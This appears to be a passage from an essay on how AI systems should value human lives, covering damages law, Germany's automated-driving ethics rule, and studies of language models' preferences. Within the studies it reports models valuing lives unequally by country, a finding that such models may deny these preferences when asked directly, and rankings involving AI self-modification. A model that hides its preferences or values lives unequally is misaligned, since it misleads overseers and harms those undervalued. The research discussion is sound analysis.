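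Legal protection could also hide an analysis that valued some people's lives less than others'. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only analyses that value every life at or above the regulators' figure. A developer that put the same high value on every life would then have less to fear if a jury saw its calculations.

A value for deaths doesn't account for injuries. Suppose a city can rebuild only one of two road junctions. Over the next ten years, rebuilding the first would prevent one death, and rebuilding the second would prevent five cases of paralysis. A system that counts only deaths would choose the first. But if each case of paralysis counts as half a death, rebuilding the second would prevent two and a half times as much harm. The designers need a scale for injuries too, and they shouldn't take it from court awards, which would make a surgeon's damaged hand count for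 much more than a cleaner's.

Valuing every death equally also ignores how many years each person has left. This doesn't matter for better brakes, which protect everyone in the car's path, but it matters a great deal when an emergency service has one ambulance and two callers, a child and a man with a week to live. Giving each year of life the same value would favor the child, but it would also give old people much less protection. Either choice is defensible, but the developer should make it openly instead of adopting whatever values damages law happens to produce.

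### Forbidding distinctions between people

Germany's law on automated driving forbids weighing lives by personal features. The law followed a report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose fourteen members, appointed by the transport minister in 2016, included philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research organization, the commission concluded that when an accident is unavoidable, a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

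An interviewer for TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car that can't avoid a collision should hit a child or an older person. He answered that the car shouldn't decide based on a person's characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

Such a rule has the advantage of applying regardless of where an unequal price came from. It would forbid a car to protect an old person less, whether because of a damages cap, a biased data set or its designers' own opinions. Testers could also check compliance fairly easily by showing a car's software the same emergency many times and changing only the age or sex of the people in the road.

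But unavoidable collisions are a small part of road safety. A company has usually made more important choices long before a collision, such as which streets its cars use, how fast they drive and which neighborhoods get the newest vehicles. A car could follow the German rule in the last second before a crash even though its route planner had put most of the risk on people whose deaths cost less in damages. The examples in the summary also don't include income or nationality, which account for some of the largest differences in damages.

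Deleting age, income and nationality from the data would leave much of the incentive to protect some people more than others. Suppose 90 percent of the pedestrians on one street are retired, because it runs past a retirement home, and 10 percent are employed. On a street beside an office park, the proportions are reversed. With the awards from the worked example, a death costs an average of $393,000 on the first street and $1,237,000 on the second. A system that minimizes payments and has data only on the street would still have 3.2 times as much incentive to protect people near the offices. With data on each person's age and job, the ratio between employed and retired people would be 4.7.

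A system with good data could get closer to the full difference by also using the time of day, the type of housing and the destination of a trip. As with the health care algorithm that used cost to measure need, the underlying problem is what the system tries to predict or minimize. If every death has the same weight, knowing the street helps the system only to judge how likely an accident is.

Deleting data can also make people less safe. A car needs to recognize children because they are more likely to run into the road without looking. Slowing down for this reason uses age to predict danger, not to decide whose life is worth more. Auditors also need the ages and incomes of the people a system has injured to check whether it protects some groups less than others. A better rule would let a system use personal traits to estimate risk but not to set the value of a life, and would have outsiders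 check the results.

### Human ratings and a model's own judgment

A developer could also drop legal and economic formulas and train a system on human ratings, or rely on a capable model's judgment. People can recognize harms that tort law ignores, such as the danger to the neighbor whose tree is about to fall. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might likewise judge sensibly in situations that no rule covers.

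But experiments suggest that such a model won't necessarily value people equally. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured language models' preferences by asking them to choose between two outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". For example, a model might have to choose between saving some number of people from one country and a different number from another. The researchers repeated each question with the order reversed, then assigned each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome.

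They then fitted a curve for each country, in which the utility of saving *N* people is

*U(N) = a × ln(N) + b*.

Comparing the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility gives an exchange rate between lives. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model assigned lower utility to American lives than to Chinese lives, and lower utility to Chinese lives than to Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when someone asks directly.

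These rates depend heavily on the curve. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*. The rate is about 10 when the difference is 2.3 and *a* = 1, and also when the difference is only 0.23 and *a* = 0.1. A model whose preferences depend little on how many people are saved can therefore produce a very large exchange rate from a slight preference for one country.

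The wording of the question also matters. A critic reran part of the experiment with the released code and pointed out that the original question doesn't clearly say that choosing one group means letting the other die. The model might have treated the options as two pieces of news and chosen the more welcome one. The critic's second version of the question stated what would happen to both groups under each option. The table shows how GPT-4o valued one life from each country relative to one Japanese life.

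| Country | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |

With the clearer wording, one Japanese life was worth about 1.7 American lives, down from 6.2, but the order of the countries stayed the same. The paper's first author replied that the two questions describe different situations, but also reported that the rates came much closer to one when models could reason before answering. Another rerun compared lives across race and sex and found roughly equal values in only one of the models tested, Grok 4 Fast.

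*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions the use of forced choices. In its experiments, models rated lives from different countries on a scale. The scores were more uniform when the scale had a neutral midpoint, which let a model value the lives equally. Without the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. Part of the measured inequality may therefore come from tests that don't let a model answer "equal". But some real decisions also force a choice, such as where to send the only available ambulance.

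In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions. They asked the same questions without context and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across these five settings, but the exchange rates between them varied. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life also nearly doubled between settings.

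The ranking of outcomes about human life was among the least stable, though this depended on the model. For one Qwen model, the correlation between rankings in two settings fell to 0.42, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it never fell below 0.96. Claude was less consistent in ranking outcomes about itself. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

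It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when it serves an outcome they prefer, including saving people from particular countries. In 8,400 blind quality comparisons, the main result was null. This is reassuring, but a model that writes equally good reports for every country might still favor some people when deciding whom to rescue.

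So far, these studies show that a model can value lives unequally, but their measurements of how unequally are unreliable. The most detailed results on how models value lives in different countries come from GPT-4o, now an old model. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures which countries they trust and whose growing influence they would welcome. A model could trust one government more than another and still value their citizens' lives equally. A developer that relied on a model's judgment would need to test it on the actual task, with the same wording and context as in real use.

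Training on human ratings doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents models with up to 10,000 driving dilemmas that vary traits such as age, gender and social status. It scores a model's alignment by how close its choices are to the average human's. If people preferred to save those of high status, a model that ignored status would get a worse score. Jurors in the earlier mock trials showed this kind of bias when they awarded more for men's deaths than for women's.

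Models can also depart from human judgments in ways that ratings were meant to prevent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and models chose between patients who needed a transplant. In contested cases, most models often chose the patient that most people had not chosen. The researchers suggest that people combine competing considerations more flexibly than the models do.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct a small Llama model's values by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, a group meant to represent the population. They used language models to simulate the citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data. After training, the Llama model matched the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of test questions, up from 73.2 percent, and its political bias fell. For valuing lives, though, a real assembly would be more convincing, and one drawn only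 from Americans would leave out the foreigners whose lives it was valuing.

### Does law have a better claim to be followed?

Supporters of legal alignment argue that it matters who has the right to choose an AI's values, as well as which values seem fairest. Kolt and colleagues write that in a democracy, legal rules ideally come from transparent and accountable procedures that the political community accepts. Private companies, by contrast, write most of the policies that now guide AI systems, often with little public scrutiny.

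Boeglin describes the political process as where people with different ethical commitments fight over which values should bind everyone. He thinks this gives law a better claim to legitimacy than any competing set of rules. The claim is strongest for statutes, but he extends it partly to regulations and judge-made law. He admits that gerrymandered districts and an unelected Supreme Court weaken it, but considers the alternatives much weaker. He quotes Nay's argument that democracy already has an accepted method for combining people's values into rules and updating them as society changes.

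Following local law would also let AI systems respect differences between countries. Boeglin sees this as an advantage, though he worries that systems could learn the racial, religious or sex discrimination that some countries' laws support. Kolt and colleagues raise the practical problem of deciding whose law applies when the developer, the user and the people at risk live in different places.

The legitimacy argument is a strong reason not to let a model decide alone whose life matters more. No legislature approved GPT-4o's ranking of countries, and people who disagree with it can't vote to change it. The ranking also doesn't seem obviously fairer than damages law. Damages tend to favor people from rich countries, whereas GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives above Japanese and American ones. Replacing damages awards with the model's judgment would change whose lives were undervalued without treating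 everyone equally.

The argument gives much less support to damages awards as an objective. A damages cap is a statute, so Boeglin's reasoning gives courts a strong reason to apply it. But lawmakers who pass a cap are deciding how much defendants must pay, often to keep insurance affordable. They aren't voting for hospitals to be less careful with children. When public authorities have dealt with safety directly, they have usually treated people more equally. Murder law protects a retired person as much as a banker, courts require the same care in rich and poor neighborhoods, and US regulators mostly use one value for every life. Someone who wants AI systems to follow democratic decisions therefore has good reason to prefer these rules to damages awards.

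### Combining the alternatives

Several of these approaches work better together. A developer could treat legal duties as a minimum that the system may not trade away, and use one high value per life, with a matching scale for injuries, to decide how far to go beyond that minimum. The same value would supply the missing *L* in the Hand formula. Auditors could then check whether the system still protected some groups less. When the law gives no clear answer, Boeglin suggests referring the question to a person if possible, so people would decide the cases that fixed rules handle worst.

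Other combinations of rules also conflict. A strict ban on weighing people by age rules out both counting the years they have left and Williams's proposal to value a child's life at twice an adult's. Adjusting damages for wealth, as Posner and Sunstein propose, conflicts with valuing every life equally. A developer can't avoid these choices by adding more rules, because the rules would require different actions in the same case.

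Changing the system's objective also doesn't change what the company owes for each death. In the two-group model, a system that values every death at $10 million spends $156 million on safety, and the company expects to pay another $8 million in damages. A system that minimizes the company's payments costs it $100 million in total. Valuing deaths equally prevents 101 more deaths for an extra $65 million, or about $640,000 per death, which is well below almost any value that regulators use. But a competitor that minimized its payments would have lower costs, so the careful company might lose business unless customers or regulators rewarded it for the extra safety.

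This is why reforming damages is useful even if no AI system is ever trained on them. With a flat $6 million added to every award, the cost-minimizing company would expect to pay about $167 million for safety and damages together, and the company with the equal objective about $179 million. The difference would shrink from $65 million to about $12 million, and the cost-minimizing company would let about 10 people die instead of 105.
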